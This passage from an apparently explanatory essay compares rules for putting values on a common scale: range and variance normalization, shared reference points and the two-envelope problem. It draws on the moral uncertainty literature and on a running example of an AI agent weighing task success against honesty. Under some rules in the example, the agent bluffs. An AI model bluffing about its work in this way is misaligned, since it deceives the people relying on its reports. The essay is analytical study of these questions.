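Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, offer an argument that does apply to two values. They keep Harsanyi's assumptions and add an impartiality axiom for conflicts between two people when everyone else is indifferent. If one person prefers the first of two lotteries exactly as strongly as the other prefers the second, the planner must be indifferent between the lotteries. Karni and Weymark measure strength of preference by the change in the chance of a person's best outcome. In the example, moving from *c* to *e* takes one value from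 its best to its worst and the other from its worst to its best, so the axiom requires *c* and *e* to have equal totals. This gives 10 = r − 8, so r must be 18.

The axiom leads to equal ranges because it measures strength of preference on the 0-to-1 scale. Karni and Weymark call the comparability of these strengths a normative judgment, and accept that it treats people as equally capable of well-being even if they aren't. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, argues that evidence alone can't settle comparisons between people, but that we can settle them non-arbitrarily by giving certain states of affairs normative significance. For people, equal moral standing may be a good reason to count everyone's best state equally, and everyone's worst state equally. It is less clear what would justify doing the same for an agent's tendencies to finish tasks and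 to be honest.

### Equal ranges for moral theories

Ted Lockhart applied the same idea to moral uncertainty in *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000). His Principle of Equity among Moral Theories says that, in any situation, we should assign the same degree of rightness to every theory's best available action, and the same lower degree to every theory's worst. A theory that ranks all the actions equally is an exception, because the formula would divide by its range, which is zero.

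*Moral Uncertainty* illustrates Lockhart's principle with two theories that each have a credence of one half. The first gives options A, B and C choiceworthiness 10, 9 and 0, and the second gives them 0, 90 and 100. Without rescaling, the expected values are 5, 49.5 and 50, so C narrowly wins. The principle divides the second theory's numbers by ten, which makes the expected values 5, 9 and 5. B, which is nearly as good as the best option under each theory, now wins easily.

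The method resembles range voting, in which each voter scores every candidate from, say, 0 to 10 and the highest total wins. Lockhart compared it to an election. Democracies count votes equally however strongly the voters feel, and he wanted a similar "principle of fair competition among moral theories". MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord apply the principle, like normalization in general, only where no fact settles how two theories compare.

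### Two-class values and rare extremes

Equal ranges can still give theories very unequal influence, because theories differ in how often their extremes occur. Some theories place nearly every option close to the top or the bottom. For example, an absolutist theory might hold that violating rights is forbidden, that everything else is permitted, and that all forbidden acts are about equally bad. Other theories place most options close together and a few rare ones at the extremes. Everyday choices often span the whole range of an absolutist theory, but only a tiny part of the range of a theory with rare extremes.

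MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord give the example of Sophie, who has 1% credence in an absolutist theory and 99% in a form of utilitarianism that limits how good or bad an outcome can be. The best possible outcome is as good as ten billion happy lives, and the worst is as bad as ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to the door, and Sophie can save her family by lying. Under utilitarianism she should lie, but the absolutist theory forbids it.

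Suppose saving a life is worth 1, a life of agony is worth −1, and the family has four people. The utilitarian range is then 20 billion, and saving the family covers 4/20,000,000,000 of it, or 0.0000000002. Multiplying by the 0.99 credence in utilitarianism barely changes this. For the absolutist theory, the difference between lying and not lying is the full range of 1, which becomes 0.01 when multiplied by its credence. The case against lying is therefore about 50 million times as strong, and Sophie should refuse to lie unless it would save more than about 200 million people. Even with a credence of only 0.000001% in absolutism, she shouldn't lie to save her family.

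Normalization was supposed to prevent a theory with a tiny credence from determining the choice, but in Sophie's case it lets such a theory do so. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord cite this case as a reason to reject range normalization. Their argument assumes that the range covers all the options Sophie might ever face. In Lockhart's version, the range covers only the options in the current decision, so lying and not lying are at opposite ends of both theories' ranges. The expected values would then be 0.99 for lying and 0.01 for not lying, so she would lie. But this version gives both theories the same stakes in every decision where neither rates all the options equally, even if the difference is trivial according to one of them.

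The same imbalance could arise between internal values. If the honesty value rated every action as either honest or dishonest, while the task value's lowest scores went to a few very rare disasters, equal ranges would leave only small differences between the task scores of ordinary actions. The gap between honest and dishonest would then outweigh almost all of those differences.

### Values without a best or worst option

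Some values have no finite range, so there is no maximum to put into the formula. Ordinary total utilitarianism, for example, sets no limit on how good an outcome can be, since adding another happy life always makes things better.

Imposing a limit doesn't solve the problem, because the choice of limit sets the exchange rate. If Sophie's utilitarianism had limits of L happy lives and L lives of agony, saving four people would count for 4/(2L) of its range. Raising L from ten billion to a hundred billion would cut this fraction to a tenth, and the fraction approaches zero as L grows. The theory would lose influence over ordinary choices because of outcomes that may never happen.

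Hausman accepts that the zero-one rule can't compare unbounded preferences, because every position is then infinitely far from the top or the bottom. Karni and Weymark avoid the problem by assuming a finite set of outcomes, which always contains a best and a worst. An agent choosing from a short list also has a finite range for each value, though the range may depend on a very unlikely option. In Lee, Kondor and Ngo's model, for example, words with probabilities of a half and one in a billion have utilities about 20 apart, so the least likely word would set the scale for the others.

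### Why the best and worst options?

Amartya Sen objected in 1970 that the zero-one rule is not uniquely fair, since other methods have "comparable symmetry". For example, one could set each person's worst option to 0 and make that person's utilities for all the options add up to 1. When everyone has the same number of options, this equalizes the gap between the mean and the worst option. Andrew Sepielli raised a similar objection against Lockhart in 2013, asking why we shouldn't equalize the gap between the best option and the mean instead.

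These alternatives can lead to different actions. In the example, the mean is 3.4 for task and 0.5 for honesty. Sen's method uses the gaps 11.4 and 0.5, so r is 22.8 and the agent tells all. Sepielli's alternative uses the gaps 6.6 and 0.5, so r is 13.2 and the agent discloses part of the truth. Both methods treat the two values alike in some respect, so we can't choose between them by appealing to symmetry.

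MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reply that the choice need not be arbitrary if we know what normalization is meant to achieve. They propose that theories with equal credence should have equal influence, which they call the principle of equal say, and use this to test each rule. Suppose one theory gives 99 options a score of 1 and one option a score of 0, and a second theory reverses these scores. The theories are mirror images, so it seems they should have equal influence. But the gap between the best option and the mean is 0.01 for the first and 0.99 for the second. Equalizing this gap would make the first theory's differences count 99 times as much as the second's, and Sen's method would do the reverse. Range normalization passes this test because it treats the two theories alike, but it fails in Sophie's case.

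Range normalization does better on other tests. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Stuart Armstrong compares five rules and finds that only range normalization has all the formal properties he looks for. One of these is that the scales should not depend on details that are irrelevant to every utility function, such as the color of the ink in a proposal. Rules based on variance lack this property. Even so, Armstrong is uneasy about giving the worst outcome such a large role. He finds it more appealing to normalize by the gap between the mean and the best option, because an agent's job is to improve on a random choice. A commenter objects that range normalization lets very remote possibilities determine behavior. Armstrong answers that his version uses the expected utility of each policy the agent could follow, so its extremes are less remote than the best and worst possible outcomes.

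Requiring equal influence can therefore rule out some of the alternatives, but on its own it doesn't rule out giving every value the same range. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord show that equal ranges give theories equal influence if influence depends only on a theory's largest departure from indifference. Anyone who wants a different answer for Sophie needs a measure of influence that also counts the options between the best and the worst.

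## What happens if every value is given the same variance?

The variance takes every option into account. It is the average squared deviation of the options' utilities from their mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. *Variance normalization* replaces each utility function u with

u′ = (u − mean) / (standard deviation),

which gives every function a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Statisticians call the resulting numbers z-scores and use them to compare quantities that have no common unit. MO-GRPO, the training method described earlier, applies the same formula to each reward. Subtracting the mean is only a convenience, since constants never affect the choice.

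In the example, task utility has a mean of 3.4. The squared deviations of *a* to *e* are 11.56, 21.16, 43.56, 12.96 and 129.96, which average 43.84, so the standard deviation is 6.62. For honesty, the variance is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.447. A unit of honesty therefore counts for 6.62/0.447, or about 14.8, units of task. The normalized values are as follows (the totals come from unrounded figures):

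| Option | Task | Honesty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: tell all and let the task fail | −0.51 | 1.12 | 0.60 |
| *b*: disclose part and do most of it | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| *c*: bluff and finish | 1.00 | −1.12 | −0.12 |
| *d*: follow the usual routine | 0.54 | −1.12 | −0.57 |
| *e*: confess and wreck the work | −1.72 | 1.12 | −0.60 |

With equal variances, the agent discloses part of the truth, by a narrow margin, whereas with equal ranges it disclosed everything. Option *e* still has a large effect, because squaring gives large deviations extra weight and *e* alone supplies 59% of the task variance. If *e* scored below about −9.5 on task instead of −8, r would exceed 16 and the agent would disclose everything. With equal ranges, the same switch happens once *e* scores below −6.

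### What equal say means

The main argument for variance normalization is based on *equal say*, the principle that theories with equal credence should have equal influence over a person's decisions. For internal values, equal weight replaces equal credence.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* defends the principle on grounds of neutrality. A method for acting under moral uncertainty should not generally recommend acts that are very bad according to a theory the person is confident in, whichever theory that is. Suppose someone is unsure between average and total utilitarianism, and puts them on one scale by assuming that they agree about worlds with only one person. In a world of billions, far more is then at stake under total utilitarianism in nearly every decision that affects population size, so total utilitarianism will settle those decisions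 even if she finds average utilitarianism much more convincing. If she instead assumes that the theories agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism will settle them. Either assumption favors one theory for reasons unrelated to its credibility.

"Influence" can mean several things, and the meaning chosen largely determines the rule. One is a value's correlation with the total. With only two values, equal variance always gives both the same correlation, which is 0.28 in the example, whereas equal ranges gave −0.04 for task and 0.57 for honesty. With three or more values, equal variance doesn't guarantee equal correlations, as with the dean's three scores. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord use two other definitions, which assess each theory separately from its rivals.

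### Influence as distance from indifference

A constant utility function, which gives every option the same number, has no influence on the choice because adding it to a sum never changes which option ranks highest. The first argument therefore measures a theory's influence by how far its utility function is from the nearest constant function.

With two options, a utility function is a point on a plane. A theory that gives option A −4 and option B 1 is the point (−4, 1). Functions that give both options the same value form the diagonal line through (0, 0) and (1, 1). The nearest point on that line is (−1.5, −1.5), at a distance of √(2.5² + 2.5²), or about 3.5. A second theory, which gives A 3 and B 4, is only about 0.7 from the line. To give the two theories equal influence, we multiply the second one's numbers by five.

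With n options, the plane becomes a space with n dimensions. The nearest indifferent function gives every option the mean utility, so the distance is

√(sum of the squared deviations from the mean) = √n × standard deviation.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord equate this distance with the standard deviation. Strictly, the distance is √n times the standard deviation, but this factor is the same for every function over the same options, so it cancels when we compare them. In the example, the distances are 14.8 for task and 1 for honesty. Making them equal gives an r of 14.8, as before.

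This calculation uses ordinary straight-line distance, known as Euclidean distance. Mathematicians also use other kinds. One adds up the absolute differences between two functions over all the options. Another takes only the largest difference. Each leads to its own rule:

| Distance | Nearest indifferent function to task | Distance for task | Distance for honesty | r | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
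| Euclidean | 3.4 everywhere | 14.8 | 1 | 14.8 | *b* |
| Sum of absolute differences | 7 everywhere | 26 | 2 | 13 | *b* |
| Largest difference | 1 everywhere | 9 | 0.5 | 18 | *a* |

In the second row, the nearest indifferent function gives every option the median utility. Raising the constant slightly brings it closer to the options above it and further from those below, so the sum is smallest when equal numbers lie on each side. Making these distances equal gives every value the same *mean absolute deviation from the median*. In the third row, the nearest constant is halfway between the best and worst utilities, and the distance is half the range, so this version leads to range normalization.

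The result therefore depends mostly on the choice of distance. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that Euclidean distance is not obviously right. They point out that the three distances belong to an infinite family, with the sum of the differences and the largest difference at the two extremes. Euclidean distance is the only member that treats all directions alike, meaning that rotating the space leaves distances unchanged.

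It is hard to say why influence should have this property. Relabeling the options clearly shouldn't matter, but all three distances meet that requirement. A rotation is stranger because it replaces each option's utility with a mixture of several options' utilities. *Geometry on the Utility Space* (2015) gives some mathematical support for the Euclidean choice. It proves that the round metric, the ordinary way of measuring distance on the surface of a sphere, is the only Riemannian metric that respects the geometry and natural symmetries of the space of utilities. But Riemannian metrics look Euclidean at very small scales, and the other two distances don't, so the theorem doesn't compare them with the Euclidean one.

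The informal idea behind the argument gives a reason to reject the largest difference as the measure of distance. If one theory departs from indifference only about option A, and another departs just as far about A and also about B, MacAskill and his co-authors assume that the second has more say. The largest difference is the same for both theories, so it doesn't capture this. The other two distances capture it to different degrees. When there are many other options, the second theory is twice as far from indifference by the sum of absolute differences, and about 1.4 times as far by Euclidean distance. The argument gives no way to decide which figure is correct.

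Equal say can also be interpreted without using distance. Leicht (2023) follows cumulative voting, in which each voter divides a fixed number of points among the candidates, and assigns every theory the same total choiceworthiness across the options. This total depends on where zero is, because adding a constant to every option's choiceworthiness changes it. If the worst option is set to zero, the rule becomes Sen's method from the previous section, with an r of 22.8.

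### Influence as voting power

The second argument is based on *voting power*, a concept from the study of elections. A person's voting power is the probability that her vote decides the result, if all the ways the others could vote are equally likely. Theories have credences rather than single votes, so the relevant question is what happens when a theory gains a very small amount of credence p.

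Let S be the total for each option before the change, and T the theory's normalized utility function. The new total is (1 − p)S + pT. Suppose B is ahead, but A is better according to T, by a gap of g. The extra credence puts A ahead only if B's lead was smaller than about p × g. If we know nothing about the other theories, then among very small leads, every size is about equally likely. The chance that the extra credence is decisive is therefore proportional to g. A gap of 8 gives twice the chance that a gap of 4 does. (Three options might be nearly tied at the top, but for very small p this is too unlikely to matter.)

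The sum of these chances over all pairs of options is proportional to the theory's *mean absolute difference*, the average gap in utility between two options. If equal say means an equal chance of being decisive, the mean absolute difference is the quantity to equalize. In the example, the average gap over the ten pairs is 8.8 for task and 0.6 for honesty, so r is 14.7.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord think that the chance of being decisive leaves out how much is at stake. According to utilitarianism, getting the right result matters much more when a million lives are at risk than when someone might be pricked with a pin. So they count how much better the new choice is, as well as how likely the change is. For a gap of g, the chance is proportional to g and the improvement is g, so the expected improvement is proportional to g². A gap of 8 now counts four times as much as a gap of 4. The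 average squared gap between pairs of options is proportional to the variance, so equalizing it across values gives variance normalization, with an r of 14.8.

The argument needs one more premise, because an improvement has a size only once the theory has a scale, and the scale is what we were trying to find. MacAskill and his co-authors require improvements to be measured on the same scale that is used for making decisions. They remark that this doesn't sound like a strong constraint, but it is what makes the answer unique. If we instead measured each improvement as a fraction of the value's range, giving both values the same expected improvement would make r 12.2. Someone who thinks that ranges show how much is at stake for each value could reasonably prefer this version.

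The proof also depends on the assumption of ignorance, which makes every pair of options equally likely to be close contenders. In the example, *d* and *e* can't win at any exchange rate, yet pairs that include one of them account for 85% of the total squared gaps in task utility.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord tentatively conclude that variance normalization is the best rule of its kind. Only variance has support from both arguments, and they think it comes from the most natural version of each. *Moral Uncertainty* finds the voting argument more convincing. The agreement between the two arguments is some evidence for variance, but less than it may seem, because both versions include a step that introduces squares, and a critic can reject either step. In the example, the choice among the three rules that count all the options makes little difference. They give an r of 13, 14.7 or 14.8,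 and each leads the agent to disclose part of the truth.

### Four shapes of value

The rules differ more when the values' utilities follow very different patterns. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord compare four kinds of theory. Sophie's absolutism is a *two-level* theory (they call it bipolar), and her utilitarianism is an *outlier* theory, with rare extremes in both directions. A *top-heavy* theory rates most options as nearly ideal and a few as terrible. One example is a form of consequentialism on which outcomes can't get much better than they usually are but can get far worse. A *bottom-heavy* theory is the reverse.

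Each shape in the following table has ten options. The last four columns show the gap between the best and worst options after normalizing, scaled so that the gap for the two-level value is always 1.

| Shape | Utilities before normalizing | Equal range | Equal variance | Equal mean absolute difference | Equal deviation from the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level | five at 0, five at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
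| Outlier | one at 0, eight at 0.5, one at 1 | 1 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 5 |
| Top-heavy | one at 0, nine at 1 | 1 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 5 |
| Bottom-heavy | nine at 0, one at 1 | 1 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 5 |

All four rules treat the top-heavy and bottom-heavy values alike, as they should, since the two are mirror images. All except equal range also give the two-level value a smaller gap than the other values, which is the correction Sophie's case seemed to call for. It is less obvious how large the correction should be. MacAskill and his co-authors say they have no clear intuition about which of the last three columns is best, so they turn to formal arguments.

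The corrections can become very large when extremes are rare. If a value gives one option in a million a score of 0 and all the others a score of 1, its standard deviation is about 0.001, so the normalized gap between the two scores is about 1,000. For a value that splits the options evenly, the gap is 2. Suppose someone has 1% credence in a moral theory that scores options the first way and 99% credence in one that scores them the second way. When the rare act is available and the theories disagree about it, the stakes are 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for the first theory and 0.99 × 2, or about 2, for the second, so the theory she thinks is improbable determines her choice.

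Equal variance can let an improbable theory with rare extremes override a probable two-level theory, the reverse of what happened under equal range. The two mean-absolute rules strengthen this effect. In this example, the first theory's gap is 500 times the second's under equal variance, about 250,000 times under equal mean absolute difference, and about 500,000 times under equal deviation from the median. A defender of equal say could accept this because the first theory has no influence over choices that don't involve the rare act. But the theories' influence is then equal only on average over all options, and when a decision does involve the rare act, the result looks much like the domination that normalization was supposed to prevent.

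### Why the options need weights

The variance depends on how many times we count each option. Suppose the agent could confess and wreck the work either by email or by phone, and the two methods have the same utility under each value. If we list them as separate options, the standard deviations become 7.39 for task and 0.449 for honesty, and r rises to 16.5. The agent now tells all, so its decision has changed because we counted twice an option it was never going to choose. Range normalization avoids this problem because repeating an option doesn't change the best and worst utilities.

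*Moral Uncertainty* answers that variance normalization was incomplete without a *probability measure*, a set of option weights that add up to one. If each of the five options has a weight of 1/5 and *e* is split into two, the halves get 1/10 each. The weighted variances don't change, and r is 14.8 again. Choosing which measure to use is a separate problem.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, is not satisfied with this reply. Gustafsson agrees with the economist Marcus Pivato's review, *Moral Uncertainty, by William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord* (2022), that the measure is an ad hoc addition without independent support. The measure also handles only some cases. If one option turns out to be two, we can divide its weight between them. But if the agent gains a new option that is exactly as good as *e* by both values, that option adds its own weight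 and the variances change. Gustafsson thinks such duplicates shouldn't affect what a conscientious person does.

The measure also lets the rule handle many values that have no best or worst option. Suppose a value's possible scores are 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The range is infinite, but the variance is only 2, because very high scores have very small weights. The rule fails if the weights stay the same but the scores are 1.5, 2.25, 3.375 and so on, each one and a half times the last. The mean is then 3 but the variance is infinite, and dividing by an infinite standard deviation would leave the value with no influence. The two mean-absolute rules would still work here, since the average deviation is finite whenever the mean is. For total utilitarianism, then, whether the variance is finite depends on how quickly the weights shrink as populations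 grow, and that depends more on the measure than on the theory.

### Values that barely distinguish the options

Equal variance also increases the influence of values that seem to matter little to the agent. Suppose the agent has a third value, a slight liking for short messages. Only *d*, the usual routine, involves a short message, so *d* scores 0.02 and the other options score 0. The standard deviation is 0.008, so after normalizing, *d* scores 2 and the others −0.5. The new totals are 0.10 for *a*, 0.19 for *b*, −0.62 for *c*, 1.43 for *d* and −1.10 for *e*. The agent now chooses *d* because its message is shorter. The normalized gap between a short message and a longer one is 2.5, which is larger than the gap of 2.2 between complete honesty and none.

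If the third value gave *d* a score of exactly 0 as well, it would need the same exception as a value with no range and would never affect the choice. Any departure from indifference, however small, therefore gives a value full influence.

The natural reply is that 0.02 is small only relative to something else. A function that gives *d* a score of 0.02 and one that gives it 20 describe the same value, while a flat function describes a different one. So the jump from no influence to full influence coincides with a real change in preferences. To call the liking for short messages slight, we need other evidence, such as the agent's refusal to give up even a little task value for brevity. With that evidence we could compare the values directly, and variance normalization is meant for cases where we can't.

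This reply works only if utilities are nothing more than a record of preferences. If a value's numbers come from some process inside the agent, a difference of 0.02 may mean that the value is only weakly engaged, or it may be noise. Dividing by the standard deviation discards that information.

Computing the variance separately for each decision has the same drawback as Lockhart's version of equal ranges: a trivial difference can count as much as a serious one. When there are only two options, the normalized gap between them is the same for every value, so a difference of 0.01 on the task would count as much as the difference between full honesty and none. *Moral Uncertainty* again replies that incomparable theories have no stakes to misrepresent.

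Gustafsson describes a case in which the method goes wrong without any such comparison. Someone divides her credence equally between two theories. She knows that a new argument will soon raise her credence in one of them to 60%, but she doesn't know which. Whichever it is, she will then choose between going up and going down. Going up is worth 5 according to the theory she then favors and 1 according to the other, while going down is worth 4 according to both. Because there are only two options, normalizing makes the gap between them the same size for both theories, so the theory with 60% credence prevails and she goes up.

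Judged from the start, her plan to go up in either case is worse than planning to go down, according to both theories. If the first theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument will favor it, so her plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, whereas planning to go down would give her 4. The same is true if the second theory is correct. At each choice she accepts a loss of 3 by one theory for a gain of 1 by the other, because normalizing has made the two gaps look the same size. The loss appears on each theory's own scale, so it doesn't help to say that the theories are incomparable.

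Computing the variance over the options in both possible choices would solve this problem, because the theories would then have the same variance without rescaling and she would go down both times. Gustafsson objects that her decision would then depend on options she can no longer reach, and argues that every method that avoids comparing theories faces the same dilemma. Equal ranges fail in this case for the same reason as equal variances.

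## Can values be matched at a shared reference point?

Range and variance normalization depend only on the numbers a value assigns to the options, not on what the options are. Another way to set the scale is to pick one difference and give it the same size under every value. This might be a difference that matters under each value, such as saving a life or having an extra dollar to spend. It could also be the gap between a baseline and each value's best option, which gives every value the same amount to gain.

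### Matching at a shared case

Shared cases work best when two views differ on a single point. *Moral Uncertainty* compares a utilitarianism that counts only humans with one that counts all sentient creatures and gives an animal life half the value of a human one. A world of 100 humans and no animals is worth 100 on both views. Adding 800 animals raises this to 500 on the second view and changes nothing on the first. The obvious way to compare the views is to assume that a human life has the same value on both. Range normalization instead gives the best world the same value on both views, so the 100 humans are worth 100 on the first view and 20 on the second.

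Average and total utilitarianism also seem to have something in common, since both are about people's wellbeing. In a world with one person, the average and the total are the same number, so it is natural to match the theories there, though total utilitarianism then settles nearly every decision about population size, as the previous section noted. Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?* (2016), works out how strong this effect is. A policy would raise the population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average wellbeing, from x to x/2. Total wellbeing would rise by

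24 billion × x/2 − 6 billion × x = 6 billion × x,

while the average would fall by only x/2. If a unit of average wellbeing counts the same as a unit of total wellbeing, a person should support the policy unless she is more than 99.9999999916% sure of average utilitarianism. Hedden calls this result crazy.

Matching the theories in a larger world changes the answer. If one person among N gains a unit of wellbeing, the total rises by 1 and the average by 1/N. If that gain is equally good under both theories, a unit of average wellbeing counts for N units of total wellbeing, and the loss from the policy under average utilitarianism becomes N × x/2. The table shows how confident in average utilitarianism a person must be before she should reject the policy.

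| World in which the theories agree | Cost under average utilitarianism | Credence needed to reject the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 person | 0.5x | 99.9999999916% |
| 6 billion people | 3 billion × x | 67% |
| 24 billion people | 12 billion × x | 33% |
| 10¹⁰⁰ people | 5 × 10⁹⁹ × x | about 1 in 10⁹⁰ |

Even moderate values of N can lead to opposite decisions. Someone with a credence of one half in each theory should support the policy if she matches the theories at the population before the policy, but oppose it if she matches them at the population afterward. Hedden concludes that any choice of N is arbitrary, because nothing in the two theories determines it.

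Greaves and Ord show in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* (2017) that any fixed N also stops balancing the theories once populations are large enough. Consider adding one person whose wellbeing is positive but below average. Total wellbeing rises by the same amount however many people there are, but the fall in the average shrinks towards zero as the population grows. So in a large enough world, the expected value of adding the person is positive even for someone with a tiny credence in total utilitarianism. Matching at 10¹⁰⁰ people only increases the population needed for this to happen.

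Total utilitarianism can dominate even when the match is natural. Greaves and Ord compare it with a view on which only people who already exist matter. The value of helping those people can be the same under both views. Suppose 7 billion people could each give up 0.1% of their lifetime wellbeing to lower the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000, and 70 trillion people are expected to live in the future if extinction is avoided. The sacrifice is equivalent to losing about 7 million lives, and the expected gain is about 700 million lives. The net benefit under total utilitarianism is 99 times the loss under the other view, so a credence of about 1% in total utilitarianism is enough to justify the sacrifice.

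*Moral Uncertainty* denies that such results count against the comparison. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Until physicists had done the calculations, that possibility would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected value, but this was no reason to think the destruction of the planet would be less bad. The reply seems right for existing people, where there is a good reason to match the theories as Greaves and Ord do, but it doesn't help anyone choose N for average and total utilitarianism.

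Different shared cases can also give contradictory exchange rates between theories. Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli once proposed matching theories wherever they agree on the relative sizes of differences in value. Suppose a utilitarian values a life at its length in years, while a prioritarian, who gives more weight to benefits for people who have had less, values it at the square root of its length. Annie and Betty are both 16, and each will live to 25 if saved. Both theories imply that saving the second girl is as valuable as saving the first. Saving one girl is worth √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian and 25 − 16 = 9 to the utilitarian, so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units. But if Annie and Betty are 64 and would live to 73, saving one of them is worth √73 − √64, or about 0.54, to the prioritarian and still 9 to the utilitarian, so one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5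 utilitarian units. Sepielli later gave up the proposal because of this objection.

Christian Tarsney suggests matching whole categories of reasons instead. If two theories both value beauty, for example, we should assume that they give it equal value unless we have some reason not to. This too can lead to a contradiction when there are three theories:

- The first values pleasure and knowledge, one unit for one unit.
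- The second values knowledge and beauty, one unit for one unit.
- The third values beauty and pleasure, and counts one unit of beauty as two of pleasure.

If each good has the same value wherever it appears, the first two theories make a unit of beauty worth one unit of pleasure, and the third makes it worth two. Tarsney answers that someone who believes in these exchange rates must also have a belief that explains why one of the goods matters more on one theory than on another. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord object that this assumes people have beliefs about how theories compare, which is what a sceptic doubts.

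They themselves suggest that theories already have a place on a universal scale. On this view, "average utilitarianism" is a family of theories that rank options in the same order but assign them different stakes, and a person can have a different credence in each member. This makes the expected value well defined, but it moves the problem to her credences, because she now has to judge how likely each scale is.

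### Matching at a shared resource

Values with nothing in common may still compete for the same money or time. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* proposes giving one extra dollar the same value under every theory. The commenter thinks this would lead to more sensible behavior than giving every theory the same range, because it doesn't depend on remote possibilities. Stuart Armstrong, who wrote the post, replies that the value of one dollar is a purely local property, so two very similar utility functions could end up with very different scales. The commenter answers that most real decisions are about small changes, so a local property is reasonable to use.

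For the agent in the example, the shared resource could be working time. Suppose an extra hour would produce either 1 unit of task value or 0.1 units of honesty value. Matching the values at one hour gives r = 10, and the agent discloses part of the truth. If the hour would produce only 0.01 units of honesty value, r is 100 and the agent discloses the whole truth. This method therefore gives a value more weight when the resource produces less of it.

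The commenter recognizes that theories that place no value on dollars could produce strange results, and suggests using a broad basket of resources, such as a small fraction of everything the agent owns. When the agent is deciding how to spend resources, a heavily weighted theory with nothing to gain from them might also do little harm, since it would rarely require any. But the agent in the example is choosing between bluffing and telling the truth, where the large weight on honesty has its full effect.

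Matching values at a dollar also creates a feedback problem. As the agent spends less on a value, each further dollar usually does more for it, so the value gets a lower weight. The commenter feared that spending on the value would keep falling until it reached zero. In a simple model, the rule instead leaves the agent's current split unchanged. Suppose the agent divides 100 hours between two values, and each value's utility is the logarithm of the hours it gets. With a split of 20 and 80, one more hour is worth 1/20 to the first value and 1/80 to the second. Matching at one hour multiplies their utilities by 20 and 80, and the best division of the hours is then 20 and 80 again. An even split would likewise have stayed even. The commenter concludes that the approach may still be sensible for learning someone's values, but not for moral uncertainty.

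### The two-envelope problem

An agent may know which two units to compare but not the exchange rate between them. Suppose a unit of value B is equally likely to be worth 0.1 or 10 units of value A. On average, a unit of B is then worth (0.1 + 10)/2 = 5.05 units of A. But a unit of A is worth either 10 or 0.1 units of B, so on average it is worth 5.05 units of B. Each unit seems to be worth about five times as much as the other. This is called the two-envelopes problem, after a paradox in which someone holding one of two envelopes of money always seems to gain by switching.

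Which unit we hold fixed can change what the agent in the example does. Suppose a unit of honesty is equally likely to be worth 2 or 50 units of task. If we hold the task unit fixed, the average is r = 26, and the agent tells all. If we hold the honesty unit fixed, a unit of task is worth either 0.5 or 0.02 units of honesty. The average is 0.26, which corresponds to an r of about 3.8, and the agent bluffs.

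The two calculations make different assumptions about the stakes. Holding the task unit fixed assumes that the task matters equally in both cases, so honesty matters far more in one than in the other. Holding the honesty unit fixed assumes that the task's importance varies. Specifying how much each unit is worth in each case on a single scale removes the paradox, but the utility functions don't supply that scale.

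Brian Tomasik's essay *Two Envelopes Problem for Brain Size and Moral Uncertainty*, on the website Reducing Suffering, gives an ethical example in which we can spare either one human or two elephants from the same pain. For simplicity, we assume that an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human. We give 50% probability to the view that all animals count equally and 50% to the view that they count in proportion to their neurons. If the unit of value is helping the human, then helping the elephants is worth 2 on the first view and 0.5 on the second. The average is 1.25, so we should help the elephants. If the unit is helping the two elephants, then helping the human is worth 0.5 on the first view and 2 on the second. The average is again 1.25, so we should help the human.

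Tomasik argues that the problem can be solved if the uncertainty is about facts. Suppose we care only about the number of times neurons fire in certain pleasure centers of the brain. If we have measured this number for a human and think the two elephants' total is equally likely to be half or twice as large, their expected total is 1.25 times the human's. Rescaling can't reverse this comparison, because the number of firings is a real quantity and we already know the human figure. When the uncertainty is about which utility function to use, no such quantity exists, and multiplying one of the functions by 1,000 reverses the result.

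One proposed solution is to hold fixed the unit we know best. *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* treats the question as uncertainty about how animals' experiences compare with our own, which we know directly. Holding our own experiences fixed tends to give animals higher priority than holding animal welfare fixed would. The argument has some force for pleasure and pain, but it is harder to say whether an agent's tendency to be honest is better known than its tendency to finish tasks.

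Another way to avoid this problem is to replace the average with a statistic that doesn't depend on the direction of comparison. The geometric mean of 2 and 50 is √(2 × 50) = 10, and that of 0.5 and 0.02 is 0.1, so both calculations give an r of 10 and the agent discloses part of the truth. The median also works whenever there is a single middle value. With either statistic, however, the agent no longer maximizes an expected value over its uncertainty about the rate.

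Tomasik prefers to avoid averaging altogether. He imagines a moral parliament in which factions representing the different views bargain and divide resources among their preferred projects. That works for a charity budget but is less helpful for a single decision that can't be divided, unless there is a rule for what the bargain should be.

### Scaling by what each value can gain

The second family of rules doesn't require the values to agree about any particular case. It chooses a baseline and divides each utility function by the most that the value could gain over it:

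u′ = u / (utility of the best option − utility of the baseline).

The simplest baseline is what the agent would do by default. In the example this is *d*, the usual routine, which scores 7 on task and 0 on honesty. The most that each value can gain is 10 − 7 = 3 for task and 1 − 0 = 1 for honesty, so r is 3 and the agent bluffs. Other baselines lead to other choices:

| Baseline | Possible gain in task | Possible gain in honesty | r | Agent's choice |
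|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual routine, *d* | 3 | 1 | 3 | *c*: bluff |
| An option picked at random | 6.6 | 0.5 | 13.2 | *b*: disclose part |
| Best option of a value picked at random | 5 | 0.5 | 10 | *b*: disclose part |
| Bluffing, *c* | 0 | 1 | 0 | *c*: bluff |
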